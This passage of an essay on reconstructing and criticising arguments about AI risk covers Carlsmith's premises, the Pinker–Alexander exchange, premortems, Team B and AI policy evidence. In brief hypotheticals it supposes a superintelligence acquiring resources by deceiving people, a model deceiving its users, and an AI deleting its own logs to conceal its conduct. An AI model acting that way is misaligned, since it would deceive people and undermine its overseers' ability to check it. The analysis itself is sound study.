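The phrase "seek power" most needs a neutral substitute, because it suggests ambition. Carlsmith's argument requires only that systems gain and keep control of money, computers or people because that control helps with whatever else they are doing. A reader who thinks machines can't be ambitious can still accept the premise in that form.

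In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the probabilities of the premises can move the total that far. For example, raising the two 40% figures to 60% gives nearly 12%. A reader should therefore treat the 5% as a rough summary of six judgements and focus more on the judgements themselves.

### Does a long chain make everything look unlikely?

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each and multiplied them to get about 2%. Trump won. A single result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method ignored how the stages were connected. If Trump survived the first three, Silver would have learned that he had misjudged Republican voters, and should have expected Trump to do well in the rest. If success in the first three had guaranteed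 success in the others, Trump's chance would have been 12.5%.

Splitting an outcome into many stages and multiplying their probabilities can produce an estimate that is too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and gives three reasons for it. People forget to update the probabilities of later stages on the assumption that the earlier ones happened. They also hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%. If six stages each have a 98% chance, the total is 89%, but a cautious forecaster who says 85% for each will get 38%. Finally, people leave out other routes to the same outcome. The conjunction fallacy has the opposite effect, because added detail makes a story seem too likely.

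Carlsmith's premises leave out some routes to catastrophe. If safe systems turn out to be only slightly harder to build than dangerous ones, his third premise is false, but a company in a hurry might still build a dangerous one. People might also use obedient AI to seize power or make a biological weapon. His 5% estimate excludes these cases, so it can't be the whole risk from AI.

In a 2021 review of Carlsmith's report, Nate Soares raised the multiple-stage objection and put the probability of the same conclusion above 77%. In *AGI Ruin Scenarios Are Likely (and Disjunctive)* (2022), he reversed the chain, arguing that a good outcome requires several things to go right. The state of the world has to allow someone to use AI well, researchers have to solve the technical problem of making AI safe, and the organisations that build it have to act sensibly. If any of these fails, the result is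 ruin. Giving each an invented 50% chance makes survival 12.5% likely and ruin 87.5%.

The reply to Soares is that his chain has the same weakness as Carlsmith's. A world sensible enough to solve the technical problem is also more likely to have well-run laboratories, so the chances of these two steps should rise together. People may also hesitate to give any step a 95% chance. Humanity could also survive by other routes, such as AI progress stalling for decades. Splitting an outcome into a chain of steps tends to make it look less likely, whether the outcome is catastrophe or survival.

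Carlsmith and Soares disagree mainly about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people could recover from a failure, and the numbered premises make that easy to see. The multiplication doesn't explain most of their disagreement, because anyone can reach 77% with Carlsmith's six premises by giving them probabilities that average about 96%.

It helps to build a chain of argument for each outcome and add up the probabilities. If the chains give 5% for catastrophe and 12.5% for survival, 82.5% is unaccounted for, so at least one of the estimates must be far too low.

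### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined, and the two instead exchanged open letters and essays, which contain much besides argument.

In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) treats Alexander's challenge as a duel and says he will fire his pistol into the ground. He praises Alexander's integrity but calls most catastrophe scenarios "preposterous". Alexander answered in October that he had proposed a debate because Californian law forbids duels, and that he would enjoy reading Pinker's words to him on a stage and asking "Really?" after each sentence. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), published in November, takes its title from Tom Lehrer's comic song about nuclear war and opens with the passage of *AI 2027* in which drones hunt down the last survivors.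 Pinker adds that Alexander's estimate of the chance of extinction, between one in five and one in three, is higher than Marco Rubio's chance of winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison makes the estimate look silly but gives no reason to think it is wrong.

The exchange could contain all of this whichever of them was right about AI. Pinker also gives good reasons for refusing the debate, such as that an audience rewards put-downs and that a debate reduces a complicated question to two sides. Alexander agrees that such debates are bad for finding the truth, but Pinker's reasons concern how to argue, not whether AI is dangerous.

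Pinker's first argument about AI itself, which Alexander quotes in full, is that catastrophe scenarios misunderstand intelligence. They treat it as a quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to a machine with "perfect omniscience". A reconstruction might be:

1. Every intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others.
2. However clever a system is, it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.
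3. (Unstated) So progress in AI so far gives little reason to expect a system able to overpower humanity.
4. (Unstated) Forecasts of an AI takeover rely on that expectation.
5. Therefore those forecasts are poorly supported.

The word "omniscience" is loaded, since a system could overpower humanity without knowing everything, just as a chess program can beat the world champion without playing perfectly. The rest of the argument still works without the word, and others have defended parts of it. In the interview *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, 2026), the philosopher Tim Crane explains why he considers the idea of intelligence problematic. The writer Richard Hanania, who has published his emails with Pinker on the subject, argued for diminishing returns to intelligence. That premise might support Pinker's conclusion better than his own does, because it would limit a superhuman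 AI even if intelligence were a single quantity.

Alexander replies with the record of OpenAI's GPT models:

1. Each generation of GPT has been more capable than the last. (Observed)
2. Models that are better at one intellectual task are generally better at others too, often without specific training. (Observed)
3. Progress will level off eventually, but nobody has a good argument that it will do so below human level. (Inferred)
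4. (Unstated) Companies will keep improving the models until progress does level off. (Assumed)
5. Therefore AI will at some point be more intelligent than humans.

Alexander and Pinker had argued about this before, in email discussions in 2022. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took part, recalls that Pinker, Marcus and others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, and he and Alexander by its abilities. GPT-3 couldn't reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then another. Alexander says that he predicted larger models would get over such failures and that Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum, and in 2026 a more advanced OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

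This record is strong evidence against treating a model's current blunders as permanent limits. It also damages Pinker's authority as an AI forecaster. But it doesn't refute the premise that every system is better at some problems than others, because a system can improve at everything and still be uneven.

Alexander also cites studies that found a general factor of cognition in animals, meaning that species or individuals that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He sees the same pattern in AI models. This may be partly because later models had more computing power and data, which would raise many skills together even if no single quantity called intelligence existed. His forecast hardly depends on whether such a quantity exists, because if companies keep adding computing power and data, the skills should keep rising together for as long as the method works.

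So Pinker and Alexander mainly disagree about the third premise in Pinker's argument, which concerns whether broad improvement will carry AI past humans in the particular skills it would need to take control, even though it has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. Whether intelligence is a single scalable quantity matters less, because Alexander says he needs only the everyday sense in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. The GPT record is evidence that AI will surpass humans at work it can do by thinking alone, such as a proof about fluid flow. It is weaker evidence about making a new pathogen or winning over an electorate, where the world's response may be slow and hard to predict.

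Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in the novelist's voice, puts the same question as "Smarter at what?" The parody's Rand notices that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it. She finds a second disputed premise. Pinker thinks humans are safer because AI depends on them for chips and electricity, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of these. This disagreement is about people, so no number of GPT models would settle it.

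Researchers could test Pinker's point about experiments by giving successive models the same practical problem and the same small number of laboratory trials, then comparing what each finds out. If newer models learned far more from each trial, the need for experiments would be less of a limit than Pinker suggests. If all the models stalled until someone gave them more trials, he would have a good reply to the GPT record.

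### Three arguments that sceptics often make

An argument is harder to reconstruct when it is spread across many interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda and colleagues collected such sources and reconstructed three common arguments against worrying about existential risk.

According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does today because it has four effects: it increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more influence, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. As for politicians, California's governor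 signed bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues find the argument largely unsupported, and Alexander rejects a version of it in his defence of company warnings. Even if the argument were sound, it would show only that people talk about the wrong thing, and a reader would need another premise to conclude that extinction is unlikely.

According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI could threaten humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or poor regulation, and since there are already good reasons to reduce these, there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues show that the argument depends on what counts as a failing. Several researchers might each publish something harmless that becomes dangerous in combination. If failing to foresee this counts as human frailty, then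 so does the cause of every technological disaster, and the premise gives no guidance. If it doesn't count, the premise is false. They add that people may have to study AI takeover to learn which failings matter most.

According to the Checkpoints Argument, humans will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. They can decline to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. Schmidt's questions are one version. Pinker gave another when he wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". The rebuilt conclusion is that humans can prevent a catastrophe by deciding well. People who campaign for limits on AI believe this too, since otherwise they would have no reason to campaign. The argument is reassuring only if we add the premise that humans will use their chances.

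Swoboda and colleagues think that chances to intervene after a superintelligence is created are worth little. They use Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and reason that such a system could probably acquire resources by trading, persuading and deceiving. This is a fair reply to anyone who grants that such a system will exist. But defining a superintelligence doesn't show that anyone can build one, so the argument doesn't answer Pinker, who doubts that skill at some problems will extend to all the others.

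### Letting language models do the work

Few people have time to rebuild hundreds of arguments by hand. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to do this for nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews that often cover AI. Two models separately summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, and a third combined their summaries. The models then extracted conclusions and premises in the same way, and sorted the premises into five types: current or past facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values.

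This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with about five premises each. For 76% of the conclusions, the guest left at least one premise unstated. Guests stated over 90% of their facts and forecasts, but left out 42.5% of their value judgements and about a third of their causal claims. For instance, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that keeping a superintelligence safe for ever would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more. The models added the unstated premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

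The models next compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments from different guests to find the root disagreements, which are those that don't depend on another disagreement. For existential risk, some of these were about definitions.

| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
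| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists mostly disagree about what will happen and why, and much less about present facts or what would be good. Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Pinker and Alexander's dispute is of the same kind. Values and definitions, such as what counts as a real relationship, seemed to play a larger part in arguments about AI companions, but there were too few of these arguments to rule out chance.

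Koçak and colleagues checked the extraction by having two doctoral students rebuild the arguments from 30 of the summaries themselves and then judge the models' versions. In November 2025, one or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 chains of reasoning, and said the models had missed some arguments. When the researchers repeated the check with new output in June 2026, both students fully accepted 196 of 200 chains and found nothing invented.

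This is good evidence that the models could extract arguments from a summary. But both checks used the same 30 summaries, so the improvement may be smaller on other texts. AI models had also written the summaries, so the students couldn't catch anything the summaries left out. The checks covered only the extraction, not whether the models then compared the arguments correctly. Guests on a technology podcast may also disagree less about values than politicians or voters do.

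Software can sort rhetoric as well as premises. Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained a program to score how much a passage relies on cause and effect, evidence, emotion or morality, and checked the underlying labels against the ratings of 355 people. In *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*, they stress that none of the four indicates whether a passage is true, because a writer can invent statistics as easily as stir up fear. A high score for evidence means only that the passage contains claims to check.

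### Where reconstruction goes wrong

An uncharitable reader gives an opponent a premise that the opponent doesn't need. Attacking "perfect omniscience" is one example. Another would be claiming that Pinker thinks AI has stopped improving, when his argument requires only some limits on what improvement can achieve. The best safeguard is to ask the writer whether the reconstruction is right. Readers who can't ask can look for a passage where the writer denies the premise or argues without it.

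Too much charity also misleads. Suppose a columnist writes that AI can't be dangerous because it's just code. A generous reader might rebuild this as the argument that software can act only through equipment that people control and will keep controlling. That argument deserves an answer, but the columnist didn't make it, and a reader who credits the columnist with it will trust the next column too much. It helps to keep one version with what the writer said, for judging the writer, and another with the best available argument for the same conclusion, for judging the claim.

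Koçak and colleagues' method is charitable in this way. They assume that each guest meant to be coherent, and fill gaps with whatever premise makes the reasoning work. As a result, they can't easily tell a guest who left out an obvious premise from one whose conclusion didn't follow. Swoboda and colleagues face a related problem because they deliberately don't attribute their reconstructions to anyone in particular. This lets them assemble a fuller argument than any one critic gave, but it also means that no critic has to defend the argument or can object to being misread.

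Some good arguments combine many weak pieces of evidence instead of linking premises in a chain. In a chain, one false premise leaves the conclusion without support, but a doctor who diagnoses an illness from eight mild symptoms doesn't need every one of them to be present. Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance to the claim that a company's next model will deceive its users, and then learns of eight independent signs, each 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One sign alone would raise the estimate only to 14%, but all eight raise it to 74%. If one turns out to be a mistake, the estimate falls to about 66%.

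Forcing such a case into numbered premises makes it look far weaker than it is. A critic can then correctly show that each sign proves nothing on its own, and seem to have refuted the whole case. This hurts sceptics' arguments as much as those of people worried about AI, since many sceptics rely on several modest points about offline backups, slow institutions and past false alarms.

When a text argues from several signs, the reader can list those signs instead of premises and estimate a likelihood ratio for each. Signs with a common source count as one, as do experts who repeat the same report. For example, if a reader starts at 10%, eight independent signs with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each raise the estimate to 74%. If all eight come from one faulty test, the estimate should be only 14%.

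## Red-teaming arguments and other review inside institutions

People who rebuild their own arguments tend to miss faults that an opponent would spot at once. Before publishing a report or acting on it, some institutions therefore appoint critics to look for such faults, which they call red-teaming. AI companies use the same word for testing a model, for example by trying to trick it into explaining how to make a weapon. Red-teaming an argument means testing the reasoning instead, such as a company's reasons for believing the model is safe to release.

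The organiser has to decide who the critics will be, what they may see, which parts of the argument they may challenge, and who must answer them. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic published its case that the risk of its models causing a disaster through sabotage was very low but not negligible. A review by METR, an outside research group, accompanied it. METR accepted the overall conclusion but criticised some of the reasoning. It was free to reject the conclusion too, but the models were already in use, so a rejection would have come too late to delay their release.

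A bad choice on any of these points can undermine the review. Critics who see only the finished text can't tell how many unfavourable results the authors left out. If critics may correct a forecast's figures but not question whether it measures the right thing, they can end up making a bad forecast more precise. And if nobody has to reply to the critics, a correct objection may change nothing.

### Pretended and genuine dissent

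The easiest critic to arrange is a devil's advocate, a colleague whom the group assigns to argue against its view. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published two experiments on whether this works as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the first. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a legal case and read the opinions of the others in her group, which the researchers had written in advance. Two of the others agreed with her that the amount should be low. In some groups a third argued for a high amount. The third person's arguments were always the same, but some participants believed they were sincere, while others believed that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

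The devil's advocate mostly led participants to think of more reasons for the view they already held, whereas real dissent led them to think about both sides. In the second experiment, real dissenters prompted more and better solutions than devil's advocates did, even when everyone knew that the advocate sincerely held the assigned view. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests this is because nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending.

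Participants had no good reason to take the same arguments less seriously from a devil's advocate, but organisers have to plan for that reaction. A devil's advocate may still be better than no critic. Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments in 1990 and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. But a company that wants to test its claim that a model is safe would do better to find someone who actually doubts the claim than to appoint a devil's advocate.

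### Explaining a failure that hasn't happened

A group that can't find a dissenter can try a premortem, which Klein (2007) describes in *Performing a Project Premortem*. The leader announces that the project has failed, and the team members explain what did go wrong. Klein contrasts this with the usual meeting, where people say what might go wrong. The team members write down their reasons separately, including any they had been too polite to mention, and then take turns reading them out.

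Klein, a psychologist, supports the method with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining an event as having already occurred makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study counted reasons and didn't assess their quality. People who treated the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons than people who treated it as possible. Someone who lists 13 reasons instead of 10 may have added three bad ones. A critic who had looked up the study would have caught this. Checking whether sources support the claims that cite them is among the most useful things a red team can do.

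Collins describes a later experiment that did measure quality. In 2016 Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced managers and engineers a plan for adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find the risks, some by brainstorming and others by a premortem. Judges who didn't know which method each team had used rated more of the premortem teams' risks as both creative and plausible. Those teams were also more likely to find serious problems that people had missed in the real project behind the exercise.

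Premortems also lower confidence. In a 2010 experiment that Collins summarises, 178 students assessed a university's plan for a flu outbreak, and a premortem reduced their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. That is an improvement only if the students had been overconfident. Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, so a premortem may lower confidence even in a good plan. A premortem is therefore a reasonable way to collect objections but a poor way to estimate a probability. A team that wants an estimate could also imagine that the plan succeeded and explain why.

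A premortem may also fail to make people change their plans. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who did a premortem became less confident, but they blamed more of their imagined failures on causes outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely than others to take action to improve their results. An AI company's safety staff might similarly blame a reckless rival or a slow government, so the person leading the premortem could ask for at least two causes that the company itself could remove.

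### Testing a method that intelligence agencies trust

Intelligence agencies have tried to make criticism part of the analyst's own work. Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, developed the best-known method, analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust evidence that supports what one already believes.

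The method did little good in a controlled test, though it sounds sensible and American and British government handbooks recommend it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, gave half a day's training in the method to a randomly chosen half of 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. All 50 then had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 features, such as the language a person spoke, were in each tribe. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

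| Tribe | Share of the population | Correct probability after the evidence | Probability if all the tribes were equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | About 35% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | About 16% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | About 34% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | About 15% |

The best answer was Conda. Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36%) chose it, as did 8 of the 24 untrained analysts whose answers the researchers could score (33%). Guessing would give 25%. Trained analysts were more likely to consider how informative each piece of evidence was, which is the purpose of the method. But only 3 of them used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 of the untrained analysts. Anyone who ignored the shares would find the rare Acanda about as likely as the Conda, as the last column shows.

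With only about 25 analysts in each group, the experiment can't rule out a moderate benefit. Most of the trained analysts also departed from the method. Only 5 judged the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, and 24 of the 25 applied their scoring rule inconsistently. A defender could say the experiment tested half a day's training rather than the method, though many people who use such methods get less training than that. In a companion analysis, the trained analysts' probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of the others, and averaging several analysts' estimates helped more than the method did.

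People can easily make the same mistake about AI. Suppose an AI model has deleted its own logs, and the evidence fits deliberate concealment about as well as it fits a software fault. In Heuer's table the two explanations look equally good. But if software faults cause such deletions a hundred times as often as attempts at concealment do, a fault is much more likely.

### Team B

Choosing critics who sincerely disagree avoids the weakness of a devil's advocate but creates a different one, as the American government found in 1976. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders, believed that official estimates understated the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. George Bush, then director of the CIA, agreed to let three teams of outside experts examine the same secret data as the official analysts. Two teams studied missile accuracy and air defences. The third, usually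 called Team B, studied Soviet aims.

In its report *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), Team B explains that the organisers "deliberately selected" people known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The team had twelve weeks to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates suggested. No other team had the task of making a good case that Soviet aims were less ambitious.

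The official forecasters had made mistakes that justified a challenge. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat who had also worked on estimates at the CIA, gives the figures in CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. In 1966 the forecasters expected the Soviet Union to have 800 to 1,200 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1976, but it had 1,601. Team B erred the other way, predicting 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by 1984, when the real number was 235. It also found no evidence that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound, and treated that as ominous. The lack of evidence should have made Team B at least slightly less alarmed, since finding evidence would have been a reason for more alarm.

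Garthoff had taken part in arms-control talks that Team B's supporters opposed, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the number of bombers doesn't depend on his opinions.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) concluded that the choice of members had made Team B's outcome "predetermined". The committee thought better of the two technical teams, which had argued productively with the official analysts. It also criticised the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate Team B's eminent members, which meant the debate tested status as much as reasoning.

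Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, one of two committee members who defended Team B, thought that picking people who disagreed with past estimates made sense if the purpose was to find out why those estimates had been misleading. He is right that such critics are likely to search hardest for faults. But when a panel is picked for its conclusion, the fact that it reaches that conclusion is almost no evidence. If Team B was 95% likely to report a good case when there was one and 90% likely to report one when there wasn't, its verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, so readers still had to check its arguments one by one.

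Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged only the procedure, when the quality of an estimate depends above all on its accuracy. Accuracy is a fair standard for historians, but in 1978 nobody could know how many bombers there would be in 1984. People who must judge a forecast before the outcome have only the procedure and the arguments to go on.

According to Garthoff, Team B changed the official estimates very little, and a more imaginative "Team C" was needed in 1976. By then the official forecasters had stopped underestimating how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. They overestimated the pace every year from 1974 to 1986, so critics chosen to push the estimates upwards were pushing this one in the wrong direction. Organisers can't know in advance which direction is wrong, so they have good reason to recruit sincere critics from both sides. A company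 that believes its AI model is safe should hear from someone who thinks the model is dangerous and from someone who thinks the company's precautions are already excessive.

### Prizes and paid reviews of arguments about AI risk

Offering prizes lets critics volunteer. In 2022 members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much of the research on AI risk, offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism of the movement. Jennifer Lin won one of the top prizes for her review of a forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Joseph Carlsmith also worked. Cotra had estimated when AI would transform the world, partly by comparing the computing power it would need with that of the human brain.

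Scott Alexander suggested at the time that institutions enjoy sweeping criticism because it doesn't oblige anyone in particular to act, and that they welcome specific criticism much less. *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*, an uncomfortably specific entry in the contest, warned about the movement's financial dependence on Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Nobody had the job of answering that objection, and FTX went bankrupt that November.

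In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that would inform its staff's views on when human-level AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Most of the winners gave reasons to expect it later or to consider it less dangerous. For example, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that people who expect to be either very rich or dead in twenty years have little reason to save, so long-term interest rates would be high if investors expected human-level AI soon. Rates were low enough to suggest that investors did not expect it soon.

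Giving these essays prizes is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was willing to hear criticism, but weaker evidence that the criticism changed anyone's mind. When it announced the winners, Open Philanthropy said the judges didn't endorse every conclusion and had liked some essays for arguing clearly for views they rejected. Publishing the judges' own probabilities from before and after they read the entries would have been more informative.

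Open Philanthropy had Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI reviewed more systematically, by philosophers, forecasters and AI safety researchers, and published their reviews in 2021. Many reviewers gave their own probability for the catastrophe he described, including Soares, whose estimate was over 77%, and the philosopher David Thorstad, whose estimate was 0.00002%. The reviewers had plainly not been chosen to support one conclusion. In a later project, 21 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, went through the same premises, and their typical estimate was around 1%.

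Some of the first reviewers gave higher estimates than Carlsmith and others gave lower ones, so a reader can't attribute the later rise in his own estimate to them, and the superforecasters' lower figure came afterwards. The reviews mainly helped readers, who could see which premise each reviewer rejected and why. A reader who had seen only Carlsmith's 5% might have thought that careful people using his method would arrive at a similar figure.

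The clearest case of criticism changing a forecast about AI came from titotal, whom nobody had appointed as a reviewer. After titotal criticized the timeline model behind *AI 2027*, the forecasters corrected their code and the estimates changed. Both sides can confirm an error in code by running the program. Thorstad and Soares had no such test for deciding how hard it will be to make AI safe.

### Language models as critics

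Language models could greatly reduce the work of criticising arguments. In the largest randomised trial published so far, the organisers of ICLR, a leading AI conference, used them in 2025 to comment on reviews of research papers. A review is an argument for accepting or rejecting a paper. The system looked for vague objections, apparent misreadings of the paper and rude remarks, and sent private suggestions to the writers of more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, who could ignore them.

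About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, adding 80 words on average. Researchers who compared the versions without knowing which was which found the revised ones more informative, though they may have seemed so only because they were longer. The models improved how clearly people stated their objections, but the trial didn't measure whether the objections became more correct or whether the conference accepted better papers.

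Like a devil's advocate, a language model told to criticise an argument will usually do so whether the argument is good or bad. Ten objections from it are therefore almost no evidence that the argument is bad. A user can get some idea of the model's judgement by giving it several arguments, including one in which the user has planted a fault and one that experts have checked thoroughly. If the model objects equally to all of them, the user learns little from its objections to a new one.

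### Keeping evidence and judgement apart

Arguments are easier to criticise when writers show which sentences report evidence and which express a judgement. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2007, requires this of American intelligence agencies. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, consider alternatives, and explain when and why a judgement has changed. These distinctions roughly match the labels "observed", "inferred" and "assumed" that readers would otherwise have to add themselves.

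The directive also gives phrases such as "very likely" a fixed meaning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale for such phrases.

| Term | US intelligence agencies | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, or about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
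| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |

An intelligence analyst would call an event with a 60% chance "likely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". Someone who reads official reports from both fields could easily think that their authors disagree when they don't.

Both institutions also separate likelihood from confidence, which depends on how much good evidence supports a judgement. Someone can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An estimate of a 50% chance that an AI model could help an amateur make a pathogen might rest on a single small experiment, and a second could easily move it to 10% or 90%. The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

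Readers also misunderstand the fixed terms. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities they thought were intended. In their 2009 study, people usually took "very likely" to mean much less than 90% and "very unlikely" to mean more than 10%, even when they could consult the IPCC's definitions. A 2014 study in 24 countries also found that people's estimates were closer to 50% than intended. People interpreted the terms more accurately when the sentence itself gave the numbers beside the words. A writer who means 5% should therefore write "5%" or "very unlikely (about 5%)".

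More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It sets out what researchers have found about each risk and where evidence is missing, and it makes no policy recommendations. On whether people might lose control of AI, it describes the disagreement among experts instead of giving a probability. This avoids false precision but makes the report hard to check against later events, because it will be true that experts disagreed whether or not people lose control.

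The report's writers took comments from a panel nominated by more than 30 governments and international bodies, but kept the final say over the text. The IPCC gives governments more power, since their representatives approve its summaries for policymakers line by line. This makes the summaries harder for governments to disown, but it also gives each government a chance to weaken sentences it dislikes. Readers can compare a summary with the full chapters to see what the scientists themselves concluded.

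### How much evidence should policy require?

Even when the evidence is set out clearly, a government still has to decide how much of it to wait for. Two groups of researchers published apparently opposed views on this in 2025. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that AI policy should rest on scientific evidence and that governments should help produce it. They recommended, among other things, that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the law protect outsiders who test models in good faith, and that someone monitor the harm models do after release.

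Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to earlier calls of this kind in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agreed that evidence is indispensable, but warned that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. Researchers find more evidence about harms that have happened before, that are easy to measure, and that companies allow them to study. Casper and colleagues added that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had demanded more evidence in order to delay regulation. That history is a reason to look closely at who is asking for delay, though a request for evidence can be reasonable even when the company making it would profit from waiting.

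The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues concluded that regulation should first aim to help people find and study the risks, and they listed 15 ways to do this, several of which resemble Bommasani and colleagues' proposals. A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents is easy to defend on either view, because it costs little and produces evidence that might later support stricter rules or show that they are unnecessary.

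They disagree more about what to do when a harm might be irreversible and good evidence might not arrive in time. Suppose that a safety rule would cost $1 billion a year, that an AI disaster would cost $1 trillion, and that the rule would prevent a fifth of such disasters. If the chance of a disaster is 1% a year, the rule saves $2 billion a year on average, so it is worth having. If the chance is 0.1%, it saves only $200 million. In both cases a disaster this year is very unlikely, so a government that acted only on what will probably happen would never adopt the rule.

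Hardly any evidence available today can distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. Waiting is sensible if a better test will be ready next year and the danger is at least five years away, but people disagree about whether it is that far away. The cost of the rule is uncertain too, so a government that asks for strong evidence of a danger should ask for equally strong evidence when a company predicts that a rule will drive investment abroad.

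## Adversarial collaboration between people who disagree

Two sides that want different kinds of evidence can each keep publishing studies that the other rejects. In an adversarial collaboration, they run a study together and agree beforehand on the questions, the method and what results would count. Psychologists developed this approach for disputes about experiments. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried it on AI risk.

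### The protocol

Daniel Kahneman thought that most academic controversy was a waste of effort, and he tried adversarial collaboration instead in his own dispute with the psychologist Ralph Hertwig over the conjunction fallacy. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had demonstrated the fallacy with a description of a woman named Linda, whom most people judged more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Hertwig replied that people stop making this mistake when the question asks how many women fit each description, and that some take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group.

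*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports the experiments that Kahneman and Hertwig then designed together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Asking for numbers didn't get rid of the mistake by itself. Two clearer phrases that Hertwig proposed did, but only after the researchers removed unrelated descriptions from the list. Kahneman and Hertwig agreed on these results but interpreted them differently.

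They and Mellers also drew up a protocol for other scientists:

1. Someone who is tempted to publish a critique proposes a joint study instead. If the two sides are far apart, they ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter.
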